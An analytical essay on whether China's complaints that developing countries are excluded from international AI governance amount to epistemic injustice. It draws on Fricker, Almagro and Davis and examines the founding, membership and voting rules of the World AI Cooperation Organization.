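# Claims of exclusion from AI governance made by states that silence dissent or seek advantage

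## What a claim of epistemic injustice is, and how states make it about AI

International AI governance is a loose collection of treaties, technical standards, summits and United Nations processes that governments, companies and others use to try to set rules for artificial intelligence. Most developing countries have had a small part in it. A UN expert advisory body examined seven prominent non-UN initiatives in *Governing AI for Humanity* and concluded that "whole parts of the world have been left out". Similarly, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western countries and companies dominate rule-making and often sideline everyone else's priorities.

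Governments also make this complaint, most prominently China's. Since 2023 China has made it on behalf of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It also censors critics at home, builds some of the world's leading AI systems, and would probably gain influence and customers from the changes it asks for. People disagree about how seriously to take the complaint when such a government makes it. The question is hard partly because the complaint usually combines several claims without distinguishing them, and the philosophy of epistemic injustice helps to separate them.

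### Fricker's two forms

Epistemic injustice is a wrong that someone suffers as a knower. The philosopher Miranda Fricker set out the standard account in a 2007 book of that name, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* treats Fricker's division into two forms as canonical.

The first form is testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves because of prejudice about who the speaker is. In Fricker and Law's *Think Interview*, a conversation from 2023, Fricker gives the example of a black woman who complains of chronic pain, but nobody takes her word seriously because of how they see black women. As a result, the people who should learn from her how much it hurts do not. In more severe cases, the hearer thinks so little of the speaker that the words do not register at all. In others, nobody thinks to ask people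 of that kind, which Fricker calls "pre-emptive" testimonial injustice.

Hermeneutical injustice, the other form, happens at an earlier stage, when a person cannot make an experience understood because their group had too little part in shaping shared concepts. Fricker's everyday example is a new father at what is still called a mother-and-babies group, where all the talk assumes that the main carers are women. Even if nobody there disbelieves him, he lacks terms that the others would grasp. In other cases a group has adequate concepts of its own, but outsiders have not picked them up and, Fricker adds, "may like it that way".

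Many speakers are disbelieved without suffering an injustice. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of her book, Fricker (2007) imagines an ethicist who looks up an academic online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and so gives little weight to his opinion on a technical debate in ethics. The academic is actually an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker considers this an innocent mistake that would not be a testimonial injustice even if the search had been careless, because prejudice did not cause it. She contrasts it with the trial of Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where white jurors convict a black man despite the evidence because they cannot bring themselves to believe him.

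*Weaponized Testimonial Injustice* (Almagro, Osorio and Villanueva, 2021) draws three requirements for testimonial injustice from Fricker and later writers. The speaker must belong to a social group whose position undermines the speaker's capacity to pass on knowledge. That group must face unjust treatment systematically, across areas of life such as education, work and the law. The harm must also be a moral wrong for which the hearer is to blame. Fricker is less strict about the second requirement. If the referees of a science journal are prejudiced against a certain research method, authors who use it suffer a real testimonial injustice, even if they don't face that prejudice anywhere else. Fricker calls such cases "incidental" and treats systematic mistreatment as the mark of the central case.

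The difference between the two versions matters when they are applied to countries instead of people. A poor country whose delegates are dismissed in the same way on trade, climate and AI could meet the stricter test. A middle-income country whose delegates are dismissed only in technical standards committees would have to rely on Fricker's looser one.

Fricker also holds that hearers have a duty to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. It follows that doubting a government's statement because that government has misled people before is not a testimonial injustice, but doubting it out of contempt for the speaker's nationality is. It can be hard for an observer to tell which of these reasons is behind the doubt.

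### What diplomats say instead

Scholars now apply Fricker's terms to AI governance. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, discuss hermeneutical injustice in connection with a UN agreement on digital technology. Mdhlane and Masisi, in *From epistemic injustice to epistemic justice*, argue that supposedly neutral frameworks of AI ethics reproduce epistemic injustice in the Global South. Diplomats rarely use these terms and speak instead of "voice", "representation" and "a seat at the table". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) asked for more "representation and voice of developing countries" in its *Global AI Governance Initiative*. China's UN ambassador, Zhang (2023), also asked for "rights of decision-making" in *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*. A co-chairs' statement from a governance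 meeting hosted by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), reads, "All countries need a seat at the table".

"Voice" is closest to testimonial injustice. A country lacks a voice in this sense when its delegates speak and other delegates give their words less weight than they deserve. A missing seat resembles pre-emptive testimonial injustice, in which nobody asks for the country's view. "Representation" usually means seats too, but it can also mean that the rules reflect a country's circumstances, and a lack of representation in that sense is closer to hermeneutical injustice.

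When developing countries object to what the AI governance debate is about, their objection can be read as a claim of hermeneutical injustice. In July 2026 the UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that the General Assembly had created the year before. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries run together, told the meeting in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that for the Global South AI is "first and foremost a development issue". If AI governance is discussed in terms of frontier models, catastrophic risk and safety tests, a delegate worried about dependence on foreign systems, some of them trained on data from the delegate's own country, may struggle to get this recognised as an AI governance problem. This reading goes further than the South Centre did, since it complained about dependence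 and about decisions by "a handful of large economies" but did not frame the complaint in terms of concepts.

One legal case shows both forms. Townsend and Townsend (2020), in *Epistemic Injustice and Indigenous Peoples in the Inter-American Human Rights System*, studied how the Inter-American Court of Human Rights treated the Sarayaku, an Indigenous people of Ecuador who were resisting oil exploration on their land. The Court gave such peoples a legally recognised "voice" by insisting on a right to consultation, and a "language" by extending the right to property to cover their relation to the land. Townsend and Townsend find an injustice in each. The first arose when judges travelled into the Amazon to listen, and a spiritual leader told them that people live in towns beneath the forest floor. The Court recorded this as part of a "worldview" and never asked whether it was true, but it accepted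 an engineer's testimony about soil erosion as fact. The second was that the Sarayaku had to describe as property something they did not think of as property.

The Sarayaku won their case, and the judges took considerable trouble to hear them, so having a seat is evidently different from being heard. In *Group agential epistemic injustice*, Medina (2022) argues more generally that others can wrong a marginalised group by excluding it, and also by including it and then responding in a way that neutralises what it contributes. The news site IT-Online described the Global Dialogue as giving every government "an equal seat", which on Medina's account would address only the first of these wrongs.

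The diplomats' phrases do not fit the philosophers' categories perfectly, because a seat at the table also gives a state a share of power. Fricker argues that credibility, unlike wealth or health care, is not a scarce good that people must divide fairly. Decision-making rights are scarce in this way. If the hosts of a summit invite only the countries with large AI industries, they may be treating the others unfairly, yet nobody may have judged those countries' credibility at all. So a state can be right that its exclusion is politically unfair even if it has suffered no epistemic injustice.

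The injustice would be epistemic if the absent countries know something the rule-makers need. Byskov and Hyams make a similar argument about climate policy, using a five-condition test to show that plans which underrepresent local and Indigenous knowledge are epistemically unjust. For AI, the missing knowledge might be how a system built on foreign data performs in a rural clinic, or in a language with few written texts.

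### Three claims in one sentence

Xi Jinping, China's president, gave the opening speech at Shanghai's World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. The day before, 29 countries had signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in the same city. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) described WAICO's creation as "a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South".

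The sentence implies a complaint of exclusion, because a call from the Global South means something must be missing. Elsewhere in the speech, Xi warned against "new historical injustice in AI". Readers can check this kind of complaint without holding any view about China. For example, Morocco's UN envoy said that 118 countries are absent from the forums that shape AI rules, as reported in iAfrica's *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance*.

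It also contains a claim to speak for others, or at least to know what they want and act for them. The evidence for that claim is whether those countries authorised or endorsed the move. According to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), the founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia, Venezuela and Ethiopia. Some large developing countries therefore support the move, but the founders are a minority of the Global South. The rest have other ways to make themselves heard. In April 2026 Uruguay delivered the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), in which the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN asked for help to take part in the Global Dialogue, including travel costs. Civil-society networks from the South have also spoken for themselves, and in CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity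 in international AI governance* they criticise the concentration of power in both American and Chinese companies.

Whether WAICO, the proposed remedy, is a good one is a separate question from whether the complaint is true. WAICO could be a poor response to a real exclusion, or it could be useful even if the complaint behind it is exaggerated. China itself has changed its remedy while making nearly the same complaint. In 2023 it supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI. Three years later its complaint had hardly changed, but its remedy was now WAICO, a Shanghai body that, as Caixin Global notes, operates outside the UN system.

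### Advantage and repression

Critics of such claims tend to raise two separate objections at once. One is that the claim is strategic, meaning that the state makes it to gain influence, markets or allies. The other is that the claim is authoritarian, meaning that the government making it silences people under its rule.

Silencing dissent and seeking advantage can occur separately. Almagro and colleagues describe privileged public figures in democracies who present themselves as victims of silencing and use this to gain political advantage, though they run no censorship. The equivalent among states would be a democratic government that took up the cause of excluded countries mainly to sell them data centres.

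A clear case of the opposite kind is harder to find because motives are hard to see, but Cambodia comes fairly close. Its Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017, and its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai ceremony. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the prime minister and the other guests called for AI that all countries share and govern. Cambodia has no large AI industry to promote and no new organisation to host, so most of what it would gain is what the complaint itself asks for. The case is imperfect because the ministry's account combines the remarks of four speakers into one, and Cambodia may also have wanted to please China.

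China plausibly both silences dissent and seeks advantage through its appeals, but neither would settle whether its complaint of exclusion is true. *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, suggests that Beijing may be acting as a spokesperson for developing countries to gain influence, but also grants that democracies should make sure those countries have a voice. Asia Times (2026) judged that Xi's call for a "symphony" instead of a solo performance "captures a real anxiety" in much of the developing world.

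Philosophers disagree about whether a state can be wronged as a knower. Fricker speaks of injustice to "a person or group", and Townsend and Townsend treat the Sarayaku as a single speaker with authorised leaders, so a state and its delegation could perhaps be treated the same way. But the groups in this literature are mostly marginalised peoples, and in the Sarayaku case the state was the party that had failed to listen. A government is a set of offices, and it is not obvious that anyone can wrong a ministry as a knower. Even if only people can suffer this wrong, a meeting that ignores Cambodia's delegate may still wrong Cambodians, provided that the delegate was conveying something they know.

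There are five main views on how others should treat such claims. The first is that the claim is just, because developing countries are shut out and China is right to say so. The second is that the claim is an instrument of state power, and hearers should treat it with suspicion. The third is that hearers should judge the claim on its evidence, regardless of who makes it. The fourth is that the claim belongs to people, not governments, so a state that silences its citizens cannot make it for them. The fifth is that others should accept the claim and hold the state to the principle it has invoked.

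## China's case that developing countries are denied a voice on AI

The Chinese government is the main advocate of the claim that developing countries are denied a voice on AI. It has made this case in texts and speeches since October 2023. At first it mainly asked for developing countries to have more say over the rules, but it later put more emphasis on access to the technology. Many people outside China, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, accept much of the argument.

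### The texts, 2023 to 2026

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in October 2023. It asks for more representation and voice for developing countries only in the last paragraph. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also says there that all countries should have "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", and that developing countries should get help to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it.

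Earlier in the same text, the ministry also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries from developing AI, and objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. A year before, the United States had restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train large AI models. The initiative therefore combines a complaint on behalf of countries with little AI industry with one of China's own. Either complaint could be justified without the other. Zambia, for example, may lack a voice in AI standards even if the American chip controls on China are entirely reasonable.

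The ministry asks for equality between states. It wants every country to have the same right to develop and use AI whatever its "size, strength, or social system", and AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. Chinese diplomats commonly use "social system" to distinguish one-party states like China from other kinds of government, so the equal-rights clause also protects China from conditions about how it governs.

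In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution sponsored by China on AI capacity-building, the UN's term for giving countries the training, infrastructure and expertise to do something for themselves. It was adopted by consensus, meaning that no member, including the United States, insisted on a vote. Xi pointed out the consensus two years later when listing China's contributions. Helping developing countries with AI was evidently uncontroversial at the time, but a state could support that without accepting China's account of why they need the help.

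China became more specific in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at that year's Shanghai conference, as China Daily reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The conference issued its *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Xinhua, on the same day. The plan's opening paragraph presents AI as a possible "international public good". Washington had released its own AI Action Plan three days earlier. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese plan made the UN the main forum for AI governance, while the Trump administration wanted other countries to adopt American technology and standards.

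The two governments then argued this at the UN in September 2025. At a Security Council debate the day before the launch of the Global Dialogue, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers" and "high fences around a small yard". The second phrase reworks a slogan American officials had used to describe their export controls as strict but narrow. China also warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI altogether. According to CSIS, only the United States pushed back, and most other countries wanted multilateral cooperation, particularly on the digital divide. The American position made China's complaint easier to believe, because the country with the most advanced AI industry now openly opposed making rules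 in the one forum where every country has a seat.

Xi raised the proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025. By June 2026 China was "stepping up preparations" for it, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), and had published a white paper on "more just and equitable" global governance.

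Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is the fullest statement of the case by China's leader. He used the phrase "new historical injustice in AI" at the end of a sentence about helping Global South countries build capacity and closing the AI and digital divides, but did not explain it. The speech begins with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and the word "new" suggests a parallel with the industrial revolution, when countries that industrialised early came to dominate those that did not. On this reading, the injustice would be that some countries have AI and others go without.

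That is an injustice of distribution rather than a failure to listen. The words "voice" and "representation", which were central to the 2023 request, do not appear in the English text of the speech. Xi instead asked for a governance framework "based" on consensus, criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, and offered practical help. China will provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, set up AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system called MAZU. This help does not necessarily give the recipients a say in how AI is governed.

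### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed WAICO's founding agreement on China's behalf on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. Under the agreement, WAICO is independent and follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The 29 signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) adds Nicaragua to the Latin American members, which brings the total to 29. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Kenya and South Africa all signed.

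No member of the European Union signed, and neither did the United States, Japan, South Korea or Australia. India did not sign either, though it belongs to the BRICS group of large emerging economies with Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa. Hárs, a Hungarian specialist in international law, thought ten African signatories surprisingly few given China's influence on the continent. The Shanghai Municipal Government counted official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations at the conference (*WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties*, 2026), so many delegations attended without signing.

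The Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News (2026) reported that Dominica signed on 30 July and that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day. These additions brought the total to at least 37. On 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026). Even if all 38 belonged to the G77, which Russia, Belarus and Serbia do not, they would make up less than a third of its 134 members.

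The agreement's text was not public when the countries signed it, but in August Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, described it article by article. The agreement's stated purposes are to make AI available to all, create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for its development, bridge the AI divide, and deal jointly with the risks. WAICO is to work only on civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need AI services with members that supply them, aligning national strategies and technical standards, supporting open-source development, and promoting "convergence" with the UN's work on AI.

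Any state can join if the Council, on which all members sit, approves. The Council can take decisions only when two-thirds of its members are present. It must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision in an organisation of 29 members. The correct figure is 14 if everyone present votes, because the quorum would be 20 and two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26 and a decision would need 18 votes.

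On this account China has no veto and no extra votes, so on paper a coalition of much smaller countries could outvote it. This counts in favour of China's case. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier institution that China founded, voting power depends largely on capital, and China holds enough of it to block the most important decisions. The agreement also seems more equal than the version that CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, promoted in a commentary a year earlier. That version had "corporate voting rights" and a "tiered" path to membership, neither of which appears in Magliveras's description. Companies may still give money if the Council approves. Member states will pay dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. The Council can also take account of a member's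 ability to pay.

The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. The Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, ratified it on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, 2026). According to Guo, China was the first to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement twelve days later and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing (Kazakov, 2026). If no other signatory has completed its procedure, one more must do so before the WAICO agreement can take effect.

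Magliveras worries that if the organisation then started work with only three members, one vote could be enough to take a decision. With a quorum of two and a two-thirds majority rule, both members would have to agree unless one abstained. But his broader concern is reasonable, since China and one partner could settle the rules of procedure, the finances and other basic arrangements before most of the founders had joined. Later members would have equal votes, but they would not have helped to form the organisation's working habits. How serious this is depends on how quickly the other 35 or so ratify.

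### Why a country without an AI industry should have a say

No single Chinese text contains the whole argument, but it is possible to put it together from several of them:

1. AI will affect people in every country, including countries that build none of it.
2. A few governments and companies decide what gets built, who may use it and under what rules.
3. People whom a decision seriously affects should have a say in it, through their governments if in no other way.
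4. Export controls and similar barriers make it harder for other countries to build the capacity that would give them a say.
5. The UN is the forum where every state counts, so the UN, or at least a body open to every state, should have the leading part in making the rules.

The first three steps do not depend on anything about China. Countries that emit almost no carbon take part in climate negotiations because they will suffer the floods and droughts, and few people think they should have to emit more to earn a seat. AI is arguably more technical, and the countries with the best laboratories may know most about how to govern it. That is a good reason to let experts design the tests for a dangerous model, but a much weaker reason to let those countries decide which risks everyone else should bear, or whether AI for farming and clinics should get as much attention as the most advanced models.

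A recent example supports the second step. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Central European institute, Veronika Blablová mentions a brief period when foreigners needed American export licences to use models from the US developer Anthropic. Blablová suggests that such quick policy changes may make China look like the more predictable partner. A hospital or software company abroad that relied on those models had no part in the decision to restrict them, and its government probably had none either.

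The fourth step presents the exclusion as hard to escape, rather than as an oversight. *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026) gives perhaps the most careful version of this argument. Xiao, vice dean of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote it for CGTN. Xiao cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the AI divide is increasingly about who can shape the technology's future, and no longer only about who can use it. Xiao then argues that export controls on chips and limits on access to computing infrastructure create new divides, while granting that "every country has legitimate security concerns". If influence over AI depends on capability, and capability depends on chips that a few governments control, then a country without influence has no obvious way to get it.

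It is less clear how much of the trap is due to export controls. The American controls have mainly affected China. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have capped chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In a January 2026 statement, the G77 named infrastructure, connectivity and skills as the fundamental challenge for developing countries. An African university that cannot afford a data centre, or the electricity to run one, would gain little from looser licensing. The fourth step is therefore strongest as a claim about dependence in general, in which export controls are one cause among several and matter most to China.

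Xiao also discusses what AI governance should be about, writing that for many countries in the Global South, uses in health, education and agriculture are "often more immediate than debates over frontier model governance". Blablová similarly reads WAICO as an attempt to treat AI safety and governance largely as a question of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. This part of China's case comes closest to a claim of hermeneutical injustice, and it matches the South Centre's objection that AI is mainly a matter of development for the Global South.

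The last step is the hardest to reconcile with WAICO, which is not part of the UN. A defender could reply that the UN route is slow and that the United States has rejected it. Magliveras, who does not advocate the Chinese project, thinks that the existing UN initiatives "cannot lead to hard law AI regulation" and that an organisation like WAICO therefore matters more. On this view, a body that any state can join is the best available substitute, and its members can bring what they agree on back to the UN. But this reply gives up the UN's advantage of near-universal membership, since most states have not joined WAICO.

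### Who agrees, and with what

Guterres accepts the complaint of exclusion with little qualification. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. He used nearly the same words at the UN in September 2025, but there he was describing the UN's own Global Dialogue, which he said would give every country a seat "for the first time".

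It is doubtful that Guterres also endorsed WAICO. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that he called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, but this describes where the organisation came from and need not mean that he thinks it a good idea. Hárs noticed that Guterres did not explicitly endorse it. The account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sounds warmer, with congratulations on the signing and hopes that WAICO will play an important role, but the ministry attributes these to four speakers jointly. Guterres's presence at the ceremony still lent the organisation some prestige. The safest reading is that he supports the complaint and is at least friendly towards WAICO.

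Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went further, praising China's leadership and saying that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. Kazakhstan is a founding member. Thailand's prime minister was also among the four speakers, but Thailand had not signed, which Hárs found hard to explain given its good relations with China. Praise at a ceremony that China hosts commits a government to little, so a signature is better evidence of support, and ratification, which may commit a government to annual dues, is better still.

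The G77 provides the broadest support for the complaint. Iraq, speaking for the bloc in September 2025, agreed with China that the UN's new forum should address disparities in infrastructure and skills. In its January 2026 statement, the G77 asked for financing and technology transfer, and for the Global Dialogue to keep "a strong intergovernmental foundation". That preference also affects how much civil society can participate.

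By April the bloc's requests were more practical, and they illustrate how a small delegation can be excluded despite having a formal right to attend. The G77 asked the organisers not to hold sessions at the same time, because many of its delegations are too small to attend both. It asked whether there would be interpretation, how delegates would register to speak, and whether all of them would get the chance. It also asked the Dialogue to discuss the energy and water that data centres use and the minerals that AI hardware requires, many of which come from the Global South. It found that the proposed programme had no place for these subjects.

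The G77's requests overlap considerably with China's position. In April the bloc also asked for a discussion of how "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase also used in China's 2023 initiative, affect developing countries' ability to benefit from AI. The phrase may not have come from China, since Cuba and other countries under American sanctions have used it at the UN for years. Still, the G77 issues these statements jointly with China, so they are not fully independent evidence that developing countries share China's views. The requests about small delegations and travel costs are more convincing as independent evidence, because China does not have those problems.

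Neither statement mentions WAICO, although China had proposed it the previous summer and was preparing to launch it. In April the bloc asked instead for attention to "the central role of the UN". Xi used slightly weaker wording in Shanghai, where he spoke of the UN's "important role". One adjective in a translated speech is weak evidence, but the bloc's joint position is closer to what China asked for in 2023 than to what it built in 2026.

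### Whether China is itself a developing country

China describes itself as the largest developing country and bases its claim to speak for the others partly on that description. Its critics dispute that description. In 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 415 to 0 for a bill that would have had American diplomats work to end China's developing-country status in international organisations. In September 2025 Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment as a developing country in World Trade Organization negotiations, though Chinese officials said it was still a developing country. The name of the UN bloc "the Group of 77 and China" is also ambiguous, because it lists China separately.

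Whether China counts as a developing country depends largely on the measure. Its income per person is less than a fifth of America's, which makes the label defensible, but the label is hard to defend in AI. Xinhua calls China "a global leader in AI development" and puts the value of its core AI industries in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about 175 billion dollars. In the Shanghai speech, Xi used the language of a donor, speaking of a "responsible major country" that provides public goods to others. In its 2025 commentary, CGTN complained that three economies produce over three-quarters of all AI patents. China is the largest of the three by a wide margin, so it benefits from the concentration that CGTN cited as evidence of developing countries' exclusion.

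China could answer that its argument doesn't depend on China being poor. A rich country can truthfully point out that poor ones are missing from a meeting, and one that was poor within living memory may understand their position better than most. This is enough to defend the complaint of exclusion, but it gives weaker support to China's claim to speak for other countries, because its interests in AI now differ from those of countries like Togo or Laos. Those countries would be buying AI systems, and China would be one of the main sellers.

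## The view that such appeals are instruments of state power

People who read China's appeals as a bid for power start from its position as a seller of AI. Most accept that developing countries have too little say over AI, but they object that the complaint helps the state that makes it by winning allies, making critics look like defenders of privilege, and justifying new institutions in which that state will be influential. A state that benefits like this would complain whether or not the complaint was true, so China's making it is very weak evidence that it is true. Some critics go further and argue that such a state harms the excluded countries by taking up their grievance and keeping most of the benefits.

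Philosophers have worked out versions of both charges, though they had politicians and writers in mind rather than governments.

### Profiting from the role of victim

Almagro and colleagues ask how powerful people can gain from seeming to be victims of testimonial injustice. Their main examples are Donald Trump and Boris Johnson. On their account, the politician first gets a reputation for saying anything at all and deservedly loses credibility. But many supporters already feel that elites and the media look down on people like them, so they see the politician's low credibility as more of the same contempt. They then stop holding false statements against someone they regard as a fellow victim.

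To these supporters, the case seems to meet all three requirements for testimonial injustice. In their view, the politician belongs to a group (people brave enough to be politically incorrect), society mistreats that group in many areas of life, and the mistreatment is wrong. Almagro and colleagues think these assumptions are probably false but do not consider the supporters irrational. People can reason sensibly from a false belief, as when someone who thinks a flight's arrival time is when passengers walk out of the terminal plans the day around it and ends up late. The supporters can also come to see the case this way without the politician planning it.

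The gain comes in public debates, through what Almagro and colleagues call a crossed disagreement, a real dispute in which one side treats the question as one of fact and the other as one of which standards to apply. In the first presidential debate of 2016, the moderator asked which candidate would do more to create well-paid jobs. Hillary Clinton talked mainly about what kind of country Americans wanted. Trump replied with claims of fact, such as that manufacturing was down by 30, 40 or sometimes 50 per cent in some places. Johnson did the reverse in a 2019 television interview. When Sophy Ridge listed offensive phrases from his newspaper columns, he disputed whether they were the right evidence of whether he took responsibility for his words.

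In such exchanges neither side answers the other's arguments. Each audience mostly hears more reasons for what it already believed, and the two move further apart, though the evidence that they do so is thin. Almagro and colleagues report that crossed disagreements became more common in the Spanish parliament between 2008 and 2012. Over roughly the same period, support for abolishing regional autonomy rose from 8.6 to 24.9 per cent, and support for letting regions become independent from 17.4 to 28.2 per cent. But Spain also had a severe recession and a constitutional dispute over Catalonia, and either could explain the polarisation.

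Almagro and colleagues argue that the concept of testimonial injustice is not at fault when people misuse it. Hitting someone over the head with a tennis racket doesn't show that the racket is badly designed. So even if China misuses the language of exclusion, that is no reason to distrust the researchers and civil-society groups who also use it.

Only part of this theory applies to states. China does not cultivate a reputation for being willing to say anything, and would rather seem the predictable power. But belonging to a group matters for states too. Almagro and colleagues contrast Trump with the musician Kanye West, who did not gain a following as a victim because the public attributed his outbursts to his personality alone. Similarly, if China complained only about export controls on its own companies, it would sound self-interested. Its complaints sound more like a matter of justice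 when it speaks as one of more than a hundred developing countries.

In disputes between states, too, the two sides sometimes argue about different questions. Suppose a critic points out that a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and a diplomat replies that Western countries have no right to set standards for everyone else. The diplomat has answered a factual claim with a claim about authority, and both claims could be true. Western officials can do the same, as when a developing country asks who should make the rules and an American official lists the strengths of American AI.

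### Taking over other people's ideas

The more serious charge is that a state harms the people whose complaint it takes up. Emmalon Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, provides a theory of this kind of harm. Marginalised groups often develop useful concepts long before others adopt them, and Davis describes two harms that can follow when others do. In epistemic detachment, an idea spreads but the people who produced it lose the credit. In epistemic misdirection, the idea is then used in ways that disproportionately benefit the powerful. Davis calls the combination epistemic appropriation. It can happen to testimony, questions and criticisms as well as to concepts and stories.

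In July 1851 the *Westminster Review* published an essay called "The Enfranchisement of Women" under John Stuart Mill's name. Scholars now widely believe that Harriet Taylor, who married Mill that year, wrote all of it. Davis does not think Mill meant to exploit Taylor. Mill acknowledged her authorship in private letters and in the introduction to a later reprint, and the couple probably doubted that the British public would value a woman's argument. Still, readers generally thought Mill had written the essay when it was most influential.

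The example shows that appropriation doesn't require bad intentions. Davis holds that its causes can be structural as well as individual, so a critic can accuse a government of appropriation without knowing its motives, which are hard to establish.

The theory is also harder to apply to a state because a state can be weaker than some parties and stronger than others. China has less control than the United States over the most advanced chips, but far more power than the government of Laos or a Chinese labour organiser. Whether it belongs to what Davis calls the dominant groups depends on whom it is compared with. When China complains on behalf of developing countries, the natural comparison is with those countries, and China is clearly the stronger party.

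The origin of the complaint is also unclear. Foreign powers imposed unequal treaties on China in the nineteenth century, and China took part in the 1955 Bandung conference of Asian and African countries, so its diplomats have their own claim to anti-colonial language. Xi even gives others credit when he speaks of answering "the call of the Global South", though he doesn't name anyone in particular. This makes the charge of detachment fairly weak. The charge of misdirection is more plausible, and it will look right if WAICO mainly helps Chinese companies win contracts, but not if Togo gets cheap computing power and a real say.

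A state also has police, courts and universities. Mill's name on the essay obscured who had written it, but a government can arrest people who use the same ideas against it.

### Governments that use anti-colonial language

In *From decolonisation to authoritarianism*, Lewis and Lall (2023) reviewed a decade of higher education in Russia and India. They start from "de-linking", the theorist Walter Mignolo's term for freeing thought from Western dominance. Mignolo wanted more voices in the discussion without cutting off exchange with Western scholars. Lewis and Lall argue that both governments simplified this idea into a rejection of Western influence, and then treated domestic critics as carriers of that influence.

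In India, the Hindu nationalist government appointed university heads who shared its outlook. The head of the Indian Council of Historical Research complained that Western perspectives dominated the subject and called for "Indianisation". In 2016 the authorities arrested the president of the student union at Jawaharlal Nehru University on sedition charges. In a later case, Delhi police argued that a Muslim doctoral student's reading, mostly of Western authors, had helped radicalise him.

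In Russia, a 2012 law lets the state pursue people as "foreign agents" if they take Western money or express Western values. In 2021 Putin put members of the security and foreign intelligence services on a commission for history education. Universities have dismissed academics who criticised the country's anti-gay laws, corruption or growing repression.

Arrests, laws and appointments are firmer evidence than an interpretation of speeches. How much the anti-colonial language contributed is less certain, since both governments had other justifications and might have acted the same way without it. Lewis and Lall also say that the concerns about Western dominance these governments exploit are "well-founded".

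Rajendra Misra's 2026 conference paper, *Epistemic Violence and the Politics of Knowledge*, describes a case closer to Davis's misdirection. Misra argues that the Indian state and its allies use decolonial terms to present development as a civilisational duty, and then call resistance to large mines in indigenous and forested areas anti-national. If this is right, the use of decolonial thought is harming some of the people it was meant to help.

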